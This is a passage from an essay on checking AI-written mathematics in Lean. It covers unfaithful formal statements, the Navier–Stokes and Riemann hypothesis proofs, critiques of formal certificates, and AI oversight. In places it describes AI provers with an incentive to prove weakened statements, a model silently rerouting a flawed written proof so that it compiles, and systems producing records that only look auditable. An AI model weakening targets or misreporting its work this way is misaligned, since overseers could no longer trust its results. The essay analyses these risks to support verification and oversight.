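| None | False for a = b = −1, because 1 is greater than −1 | No |
| a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 | Leaves out smaller numbers, such as a = b = ½ | Yes |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b < 0 | No numbers meet the assumptions | Yes |
| a + b ≥ 0 | Covers cases where the square root has no real value | Yes |

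The last row depends on a convention in Lean. Lean functions have to return something for every input, so Mathlib gives them default values where mathematicians would call the function undefined. For example, it defines the square root of a negative number as 0. With a = 10 and b = −1, the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5, which is true but has nothing to do with the square root of −10.

A prover would fail only on the version without assumptions. A system that writes its own statements and is rewarded for accepted proofs therefore has an incentive to write weaker statements. Developers can at least make the statement easy to inspect. Axiom Math's AxiomProver puts the statement in one file and the proof in another, as Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang explain in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026).

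A faulty formal statement can also make a famous problem easy. An earlier version of the P versus NP statement in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* had an encoding error that put every problem in NP. Proving P ≠ NP would then have required only one problem outside P, and mathematicians have known such problems for decades. The collection also states the possible answers as separate targets, because "P = NP or P ≠ NP" is true by logic alone.

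An experienced reader can miss an error in a formal statement. In a project on prime numbers, GitHub Copilot translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean. Lean treated 3 and 2 as natural numbers, whose division drops the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) says he probably hadn't reviewed the translation carefully enough, since it compiled and "looked" right. AlphaProof quickly proved the wrong inequality, whereas a human formalizer might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy.

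Tao calls this a minor setback, because the error would have surfaced when someone tried to use the lemma in a later proof. That is a good reason not to worry much about intermediate results. But the final theorem of a project has no later step to expose a mistake, so people need to check its statement directly.

### Proving a theorem and checking a written proof

People use "autoformalization" for two tasks that they need to keep separate. One is finding out whether a statement is true, and any proof that passes the kernel will do if the formal statement is faithful. The other is checking whether a particular written proof is right, which requires a formal version that follows that proof's definitions, lemmas and steps.

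*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a protocol in which one copy of GPT-5 writes a proof and another criticizes it until it passes. The prover then translates the proof into Lean, a person compares the premises and conclusion with those of the original theorem, and Lean checks the rest. If the person and Lean make no mistakes, the formal proof is valid. Le Duc and Liberti stress that the written proof may still be invalid, because nobody has compared the two arguments.

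Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that Lean code can compile without matching the argument it was meant to formalize. They wrote an incorrect proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean code that compiles, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was correct.

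Bastounis and colleagues also supplied a correct proof about symmetric matrices that changed coordinates to make the matrix diagonal and then added up squares. The model returned a valid proof that skipped the change of coordinates. The researchers attribute both results to how such systems work. A system revises its code until Lean accepts it and uses the written proof only as a guide, so repairing an error in that proof or taking another route counts as success.

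### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Their main example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the speed of a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force, can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of AI agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

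Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest results in the Lean code. In one, F is a known smooth function and φ is the solution of an equation that involves F. The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m by using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean version needs order m + 5:

- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ is the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m + 4 reaches, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative. The difference comes from an infinite sum over frequencies k, whose terms shrink roughly like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean proof.

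The other estimate helps show that two solutions of the equations must agree. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between them, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact in place of a published theorem that the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not dispute the formal statement. They object to inferring from the code that the written proof is also correct. They expressly make no claim about whether it is correct, but they want it to go through ordinary peer review.

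OpenAI could reply that it never promised a line-by-line translation. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's public repository for the code, describes the code as formalizing the paper's "results". The Navier–Stokes results it lists are two final theorems, one for fluid filling all of space and one for periodic flow. If "results" means those theorems, the description is accurate.

The weaker estimates don't make the theorem doubtful, because the kernel checked that they are enough to prove it, as with the altered lemmas in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof could use one more derivative because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. But anyone who later cites the paper's stronger estimate has to rely on the written argument.

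There is a separate dispute over which problem OpenAI chose to solve. The official description from 2000 offers four alternatives, any of which settles the prize question, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an external force. Most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematician Luis Silvestre agrees that the Clay problem is settled but tells Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved." Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a contrived force. A formal statement can therefore match the official text without capturing what most experts wanted to know.

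### Whether faithful translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate faithfully in every case. Their proof uses definitions that may fail to define anything. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which a polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 with whole-number coefficients has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x₉. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists.

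A simpler example uses the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, with two unknowns. It has a solution for every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation because the textbook's definition of r fails.

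By their standard, a trustworthy translator should decline such a text. They prove that no program can determine, for every polynomial of this kind, whether N exists. This holds even if the program has an oracle for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. More complicated definitions lead to harder problems, without limit. So no system can, for every text, either translate it faithfully or correctly report that it can't be translated.

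This result concerns a system that must answer correctly every time. An automated translator could still handle ordinary papers well and leave the rest to people. Bastounis and colleagues agree that it would have to answer "I don't know" in many cases. Human translators have no general method for these cases either, yet they have formalized a great deal of mathematics.

The result also assumes that the translator has to settle whether N exists. The translator could instead write "for some n, the equation has no solution" as a separate formal claim and leave the prover to establish it. Writing the claim takes a line or two, whether or not it is true. The difficulty then lies in proving it, where mathematicians expect difficulty. The Navier–Stokes mismatches arose because the formal proof took a different route from the written one, not because of undefined quantities.

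Bastounis and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that compiling a translation doesn't show that it has the intended meaning. They overstate the risk when they suggest that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything that depends on it. A theorem with a valid formal proof is true as written, and later proofs can use it only in that form. A wrong definition is more serious because it gives the wrong meaning to every later statement that uses it.

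### How often translations keep the meaning

Published measurements cover anything from a single statement to a whole book, so they can't be combined into one accuracy figure. In November 2025, Le Duc and Liberti reported that their protocol had closed almost a third of 66 conjectures about numbers. They warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet, because formalizing them, partly by hand, was taking much longer than expected.

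In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta had counted 56 percent of the target statements in one book as formalized, but a reader could not find one without a fatal error. Another reader looked at a book on algebraic geometry and found that the system had succeeded only with results already in Mathlib. These comments cover two of the 26 books, so they don't give an error rate for the collection, but they show that a count of verified declarations can be almost meaningless as a measure of faithful translation.

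A smaller audit, by Mickus and Petkevičius, examined ten related formalization projects on Prove2Me, the platform that Anthropic's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem. The projects concern ways to multiply large whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Of the five projects that the platform marked as proved, three established the full claim and two covered only particular numerical cases. Mickus and Petkevičius examined what the statements meant and relied on the platform's report that the proofs had passed the kernel.

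They also studied a session in which a DeepSeek model worked on one of the campaign's open targets. The model produced 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel accepted, but it did not prove the target.

### Ways to test a formal statement

Human review is the most direct test. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research on economics and computation, describes a workflow in which someone who can read Lean checks only the statements and definitions. Reviewers can still overlook a small detail, as with n^(3/2), and 5,600 lines of definitions are a lot to read carefully.

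A reviewer who can't read Lean may ask a model to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the translation with the original statement. This can reveal a missing assumption or a wrong conclusion, but it works less well for errors involving default values and number types. A model could easily render Lean's n^(3/2) as "n to the power three halves", which is what the mathematicians intended but not what the code means. Translating a formal proof back is no easier, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, because someone must check both that the new prose matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original.

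Another test is to derive consequences that a faithful statement should have, though this finds only the problems that somebody thought to look for. For the inequality in the table, setting a = b = ½ should give ½ ≤ ½. The version that requires both numbers to be at least 1 fails because it doesn't cover this case. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* runs such tests every time the code changes. Some check that a definition describes at least one object, and a check like that would have caught a contradiction in an earlier version of its Yang–Mills statement.

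Searching for counterexamples works well against false statements. A program that tries small values would find the zeros in Buzzard's example immediately. True statements that are too weak, however, have no counterexamples. To guard against these, the collection requires that contributors include a test whenever they change a statement, showing that the new version isn't trivially provable or refutable. A weakened statement can still pass this test if it is hard to prove.

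The most reliable method is to match the statement against one that experts have already reviewed. The collection's version of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, comes with a proof that it is equivalent to Mathlib's. When the wording and definitions are identical, comparator can confirm the match automatically. The method can't detect an error in the reviewed statement, and it doesn't help with concepts that no trusted library contains yet, which new research often introduces.

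### Judges of meaning

When developers have no trusted statement to compare against and too much for people to read, they turn to language models again. Meta's project relied mainly on other AI models to check whether its translations were faithful, and these checks did not prevent the errors that Lean users found. According to the project page *TauCeti*, AI agents also write and review the library behind Axiom's classification theorem, although people control its plans. A judge may therefore still decide what a theorem means, even though the kernel checks the proof.

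Comparing a statement with its source is usually less work than checking a proof, and models can help with it. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in about three minutes, though the prompts named the passage and suggested that something was wrong. Bastounis and colleagues found that checking such discrepancies by hand was delicate and very time-consuming.

Mickus and Petkevičius cite error rates from LeanTrail, a project that matches papers with their Lean code, for two newer judges. Of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as formalized, 17.9 percent had a formal statement weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4 percent of the results that the code had formalized. If people relied on GPT-6 Sol to approve translations, they would still have to review almost half of the good ones themselves, mixed in with all the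 bad ones.

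## The Riemann proof and OpenAI's October 2026 papers

Two releases in the autumn of 2026 publicly tested formal checking. On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers, some of them with Lean code. On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consisted of Lean code and a four-page note, and the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it within a day. Many of OpenAI's papers had still not undergone the same checks five weeks after their release.

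### What OpenAI released

OpenAI put 722 papers from 17 branches of mathematics on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The company said its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

Published counts of the results and the formal proofs disagree. In November, DeMillo and Lipton gave 372 open problems with full or partial solutions and 162 papers verified in Lean. On 20 November, Quanta Magazine put the number of results at 377, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Kevin Buzzard wrote on his blog Xena on 12 November that around 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but in the same post he counted 290 theorems with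 code. The counts may differ partly because people count different things, since a paper can come with Lean code that proves only some of its results.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. Roughly 400 of the papers have no code, and their actual error rate may be higher than three withdrawals suggest, since these reflect only errors that somebody has found and reported. OSVerify, the error-finding method described earlier, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that its developers reviewed, though the main conclusions held.

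### Four questions about Lean code

Buzzard's post lists four questions that readers should ask before they believe that Lean has confirmed an AI-written result:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, without altered definitions or extra axioms?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

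Software can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics. About 38 of OpenAI's 290 formalizations fail the first because their code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that Lean had confirmed the full result.

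OpenAI never claimed that it had. The company presented the code as accompanying the papers, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some formalizations were finished. Still, the number of papers with Lean code is a poor guide to how much Lean has verified. If the other 252 or so developments pass every test, Lean will have confirmed the main theorems of about 35 percent of the 722 papers.

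Buzzard pointed out that nobody had run the tests on many of those developments, although the code was public and anyone could. He had no reason to expect the developments to fail. Compiling a few hundred projects mostly takes computer time, but comparing their formal statements with papers in 17 branches of mathematics takes specialists, who would have to choose to do this instead of their own research.

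### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every complex number except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other points have real part ½. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

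Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge's was more likely than most to be right, because he is an established researcher with a fellowship at Harvard and a job at Anthropic, and he had spent months guiding Claude through the problem, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. His code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and which mathematicians use to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those ending in 7.

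Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 17 years to read at 40 pages a day. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. He therefore released only the Lean version, which has 17,374,215 lines. Because he released no written proof, he avoided the problem in the Navier–Stokes dispute, where the written proof and the Lean proof took different routes. People had to read only the formal statement.

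### The statement was already in Mathlib

Mathlib already contained that statement, so Alpöge and Claude did not write it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Mathlib writes those negative even numbers as −2 × (n + 1) instead of −2 × n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the convention that spoiled Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

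The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. An early formulation lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that its truth depended on the value Lean returned at 1, which nobody had chosen. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Loeffler and Stoll later proved that the value is about −0.98, so by luck the omission did not matter.

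Specialists had settled how to state the theorem long before there was a proof to check. They had no reason to hurry and nothing to gain from a convenient wording, and the prover had no say in it. Fukui argues that these specialists were the real referees of Alpöge's theorem, and that a statement written by the prover deserves more scrutiny.

Few results have a formal statement as easy to understand as that of the Riemann hypothesis, which requires knowing only three conditions and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and a new theorem in an ordinary paper may involve a concept that its author has just invented.

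### Certified in a day

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, appeared on 21 November. It certifies both the statement and the proof by answering Buzzard's four questions in turn, using Mathlib's vetted definition to answer the first.

Dozens of people compiled the Lean code for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and obtained identical exported proofs. One of them was Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who edits a number theory journal. The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules (Lean's code files) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

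To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a short file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool built into con-leche, the checker that Joachim Breitner had just finished, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical, so nobody had changed a definition. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

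The fourth question took the most computing. Sutherland exported the proof to a data file of about 62 gigabytes, which contains no code that could interfere with a checker. By 22:05 UTC, his log showed these results:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
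| con-leche, latest version | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished about 21:55 |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | No verdict | |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported file | Still running | One thread only |

A person had to interpret the checkers' results. The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. Five of lean4lean's modules first stopped at a step limit and passed after Sutherland raised it. By the time of the joint statement, con-ron and the official kernel had also accepted the exported proof.

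Sutherland also connected the theorem to facts about whole numbers that others had already formalized. Guy Robin had shown that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the sum of a number's divisors, and Jeffrey Lagarias had found a similar one. Neither inequality involves the zeta function. The connection is a good test of whether the formal theorem means what it should, because a serious mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would probably have prevented anyone from proving the equivalence.

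The volunteers probably worked so quickly in large part because the theorem was famous. Fukui points out that the case doesn't show whether so many people would have lent their computers overnight if the same files had come from an unknown author. The 722 papers from October had a well-known author, but no single paper attracted that kind of effort.

### Shortening and explaining the proof

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines of code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that comparator confirmed the statements and six kernels accepted the new proof after a five-hour run. Nobody had to compare it with the original to check that no essential step was missing. A written proof would have to be refereed from scratch after more than 99 percent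 of its text was cut.

The short version isn't an explanation either, and according to its documentation, no mathematician has read it through. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims but doesn't prove any of them outright, and it takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. On 24 November, three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a readable proof as one of its goals.

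Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. After Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, found with the help of AI models. The draft may still be repairable. By the next day there was no serious doubt that Masullo's conclusion was true, but the reported problems show that the truth of a theorem is little evidence that a particular proof of it is correct.

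### Who checks the definitions?

DeMillo and Lipton are the most thorough critics of formal certificates. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticize it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. They apply the same view to OpenAI's release and raise three objections, about specification, regress and utility.

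DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is that a flawless proof of the wrong statement is worthless. They illustrate it with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had tacitly assumed a solid without holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed another century to find the right definition. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes in long formal definitions that nobody reads.

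*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues more generally that machines can't solve this alone. Suppose a program has to check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The program can only compare formal objects, so it needs a formal version of Q, S′. Then someone has to check that S′ expresses Q. The checking ends only when a person judges that some formal statement has the intended meaning.

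This argument is correct, and the people who certified the Riemann proof accepted its conclusion, since they relied on experts to vet the statement. But those experts only have to judge three conditions and the definitions behind them, which is feasible, unlike judging 17 million lines. Euler also made his mistake in ordinary prose, which let him leave his assumption unstated. In Lean, he would at least have had to specify which solids he meant.

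DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that, for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle down and formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". The Riemann proof, which came out in the same month as their paper, is a very clear counterexample. The objection is much stronger against the October papers, where the AI system often wrote the formal statement.

### Who checks the checker?

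The regress objection is that a proof checker is software that runs on other software, all written by fallible people. DeMillo and Lipton cite a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a flaw into a program whose source code looks clean. They argue that to believe a Lean proof, a mathematician must trust the AI's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel.

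The AI's reasoning doesn't belong on that list, because the kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from. The translation of the proof doesn't belong there either, unlike the translation of the statement. The compiler and kernel do, and the bugs discovered in 2026 show that the worry about them is reasonable. DeMillo and Lipton blame the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture on blind spots that Lean's kernel and nanoda shared, although de Moura says the two failed because of unrelated mistakes.

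The Riemann check was well protected against such failures. The checkers were written independently in several programming languages, so an invalid proof would have passed only if all of them had wrongly accepted it. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, are themselves formally verified. DeMillo and Lipton are right that checking will always require some trust in compilers and hardware.

Human refereeing, the alternative to automated checking, also has a regress, because the only check on a referee is another referee. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof combined about 250 pages with three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that a panel of referees worked on it for years and ended up "99% certain", unable to check all the computations. Hales and his collaborators settled the matter with a formal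 proof, which they completed in 2014.

Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". Drawing on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, he describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who won't be convinced without good reason. Lean acts as a mechanical skeptic. Someone who sees only Lean's certificate hasn't taken part in the dialogue and, in Friedman's view, doesn't yet know that the theorem is true.

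He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets the circle at three points, and by failing they begin to see why the claim is true. A message from Lean that a proof is accepted gives no comparable insight into why the result holds.

By this standard, though, mathematicians know few of the theorems they use. Fukui cites research that describes them accepting much of their field on the word of others, without readers or referees checking every step. Relying on Lean also differs from relying on most authorities, because a doubter can rerun the check. con-leche takes under four minutes to check the Riemann proof on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Friedman could fairly answer that rerunning a program is not the same as being convinced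 by an argument. That difference gives mathematicians a reason to study the proof, though it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

### Correct but not understood

DeMillo and Lipton's last objection applies even if the definitions are right and the checker is perfect. They argue that a proof nobody can read conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified", and that its utility is effectively zero if a graduate student can't learn a new idea from it.

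Knowing only that a theorem is true can be valuable. Many theorems in number theory begin with "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The guarantee is now unconditional, and a programmer can rely on it without understanding the new proof. Nobody can safely use the conclusion of a conditional theorem until the condition is proved. DeMillo and Lipton miss this point when they remark, correctly, that such theorems stay valid whichever way the condition turns out.

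Henry Cohn of MIT makes a better case for understanding in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest essay on Terence Tao's blog from September (Cohn, 2026). He accepts that AI solutions may be correct and may contain important new ideas, but he finds many of them cryptic and needlessly complicated, and calls the result "math slop". He considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all", because a discovery adds little to human knowledge until other people have absorbed it. Technical debt is a programmer's term for work that a quick fix leaves for later, which in this case is explaining what the AI system left unexplained.

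Fukui writes of an "understanding debt" in the Riemann case. Alpöge wanted to transfer a method that Stepanov had developed for a related problem, and Claude suggested one of the decisive choices, the length of a chain of constructions. Lean has confirmed that the choice works, but unless someone understands why, nobody can tell whether the same device would help with another problem. Checking the proof with more kernels would not solve this problem.

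The proof didn't necessarily leave people worse off, since before November they had neither a proof nor an explanation. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, instead of keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. AI systems can also help supply the missing explanations, and they and their human partners rewrote the Riemann proof in only five days. It is less clear how much the new version helps anyone understand the argument.

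Juhász's reply doesn't fully address a concern about incentives. Cohn observes that mathematicians get less credit for explaining or polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they come to understand it better than its author. A company that publishes hundreds of solutions therefore does the work that brings the most credit and leaves the rest to others. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medalists call the companies' push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". The declaration came out on 11 September, almost four weeks before OpenAI released its papers.

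### What referees are still for

Fukui separates five of the jobs that a journal referee does at once: checking that the argument is correct, checking that it proves what the paper claims, judging whether the result matters, judging whether others can understand it, and helping to decide who gets credit. A proof checker does the first completely and helps with the second. Most of OpenAI's 722 papers also need a referee to judge whether their results matter, which was unnecessary for the Riemann hypothesis.

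Referees have never checked proofs as reliably as outsiders assume. Fukui quotes the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about prime factors, passed peer review and appeared in 2021 in a journal where he is chief editor, though he took no part in the decision. Most mathematicians don't accept the proof, because in 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought could not be repaired. No referee checked Alpöge's proof, but the Lean community had full confidence in it after a day.

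Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, has first-hand experience of the alternative. In 2026 he sent a journal a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer thought it almost certainly contained an error but didn't look for one, and advised him to formalize the proof in Lean with AI help. He spent months doing so. One step required that certain expressions never equal a square number, but his manuscript showed only that they were not squares as formulas. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

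Lean accepted the rest of the argument on the condition that the missing claim was true, so he had to write that claim down as a separate assumption. He could then see that his sixty pages contained no proof of it, though Lean had not pointed to the error. This is an attractive way for an editor to handle a long and doubtful submission, because the author does the work of checking instead of the referee.

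For famous problems, Fukui proposes a public registry of formal statements that experts agree on in advance. Anyone could submit a proof, a kernel would check it, and comparator would confirm that it proved the registered statement. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures is an early version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, still requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui thinks these rules suit a time when nobody could check correctness directly. Some of that delay might still be useful if it gives people a reason to write the proof out.

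Most other proposals test whether a person understands the work, not whether it is correct. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to pick one theorem and present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts nearly all reasonable proposals for talks. A representative would have to defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want universities to hire mathematicians based on talks, discussions and oral examinations, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability.

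Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, adds that mathematicians will have to decide openly which results are worth their attention. For a long time they relied heavily on a theorem's difficulty to judge this, since a result that was very hard to prove usually mattered. He compares easily produced proofs to a discovery of alchemy, after which nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering the price of gold.

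Theoretical computer science has moved fastest. The organizers of FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, began asking researchers in early December how it should change. STOC, the other, has already adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, and each paper needs a video in which one of its authors explains the work. Alpöge would have found such a video hard to make in November because, as he said openly, he had not yet mastered the mathematics behind his proof.

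## What proof checking offers for overseeing other AI work

The volunteers who certified the Riemann proof had a statement that experts had agreed on in advance and checkers that anyone could run. Most of the work people want to give AI systems comes with neither, so whether progress on proofs helps people oversee it depends on what a checker would have to check.

### From theorems to advice

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

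| Work | Statement | In place of the proof | Checker | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A theorem in Lean | A Lean proof | The kernel | Assurance that the statement is faithful |
| Software with a written specification | The program does what the specification requires | A proof about the code | A proof checker | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Algorithms and theory in AI research | A theorem about a training method | A written or formal proof | A judge or a proof checker | Evidence that real systems meet the assumptions |
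| Experiments | "Method A beats method B" | Data, code and logs | Reruns and a critical reader | Assurance that the comparison is fair and the result general |
| Advice or policy | "This will do more good than harm" | Reasons and forecasts | Experts and, much later, events | An agreed meaning of success |

Software comes closest to mathematics. If an AI system translates a program from C into Rust, a proof checker can confirm that the two programs behave identically on every permitted input. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and add that the new program should be free of certain security holes. Checking this requires someone to list the kinds of hole and specify what an attacker can do. Con-leche, the verified proof checker that Claude wrote, shows that AI systems can already produce useful verified software.

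Lean can also check theorems about AI, and it has checked one about debate. But such theorems often assume that training finds the best strategy, and Lean can't confirm that this is true of an actual neural network.

Experiments need a different kind of check. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give an invented example in which an AI agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, up from 52.3 for an older method. Both numbers are right, but they come from different versions of the test, so the 5.8-point gain is meaningless. Rerunning the new method would take 40 minutes of computing time and give 58.1 again, without revealing the mistake, which a reviewer could find in about three seconds by comparing the two configuration files. Qian and Ge want AI systems to link each claim to its evidence and settings, so that reviewers can do the quick checks first.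 The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no results, and Qian and Ge acknowledge that a system could learn to produce records that only look easy to audit.

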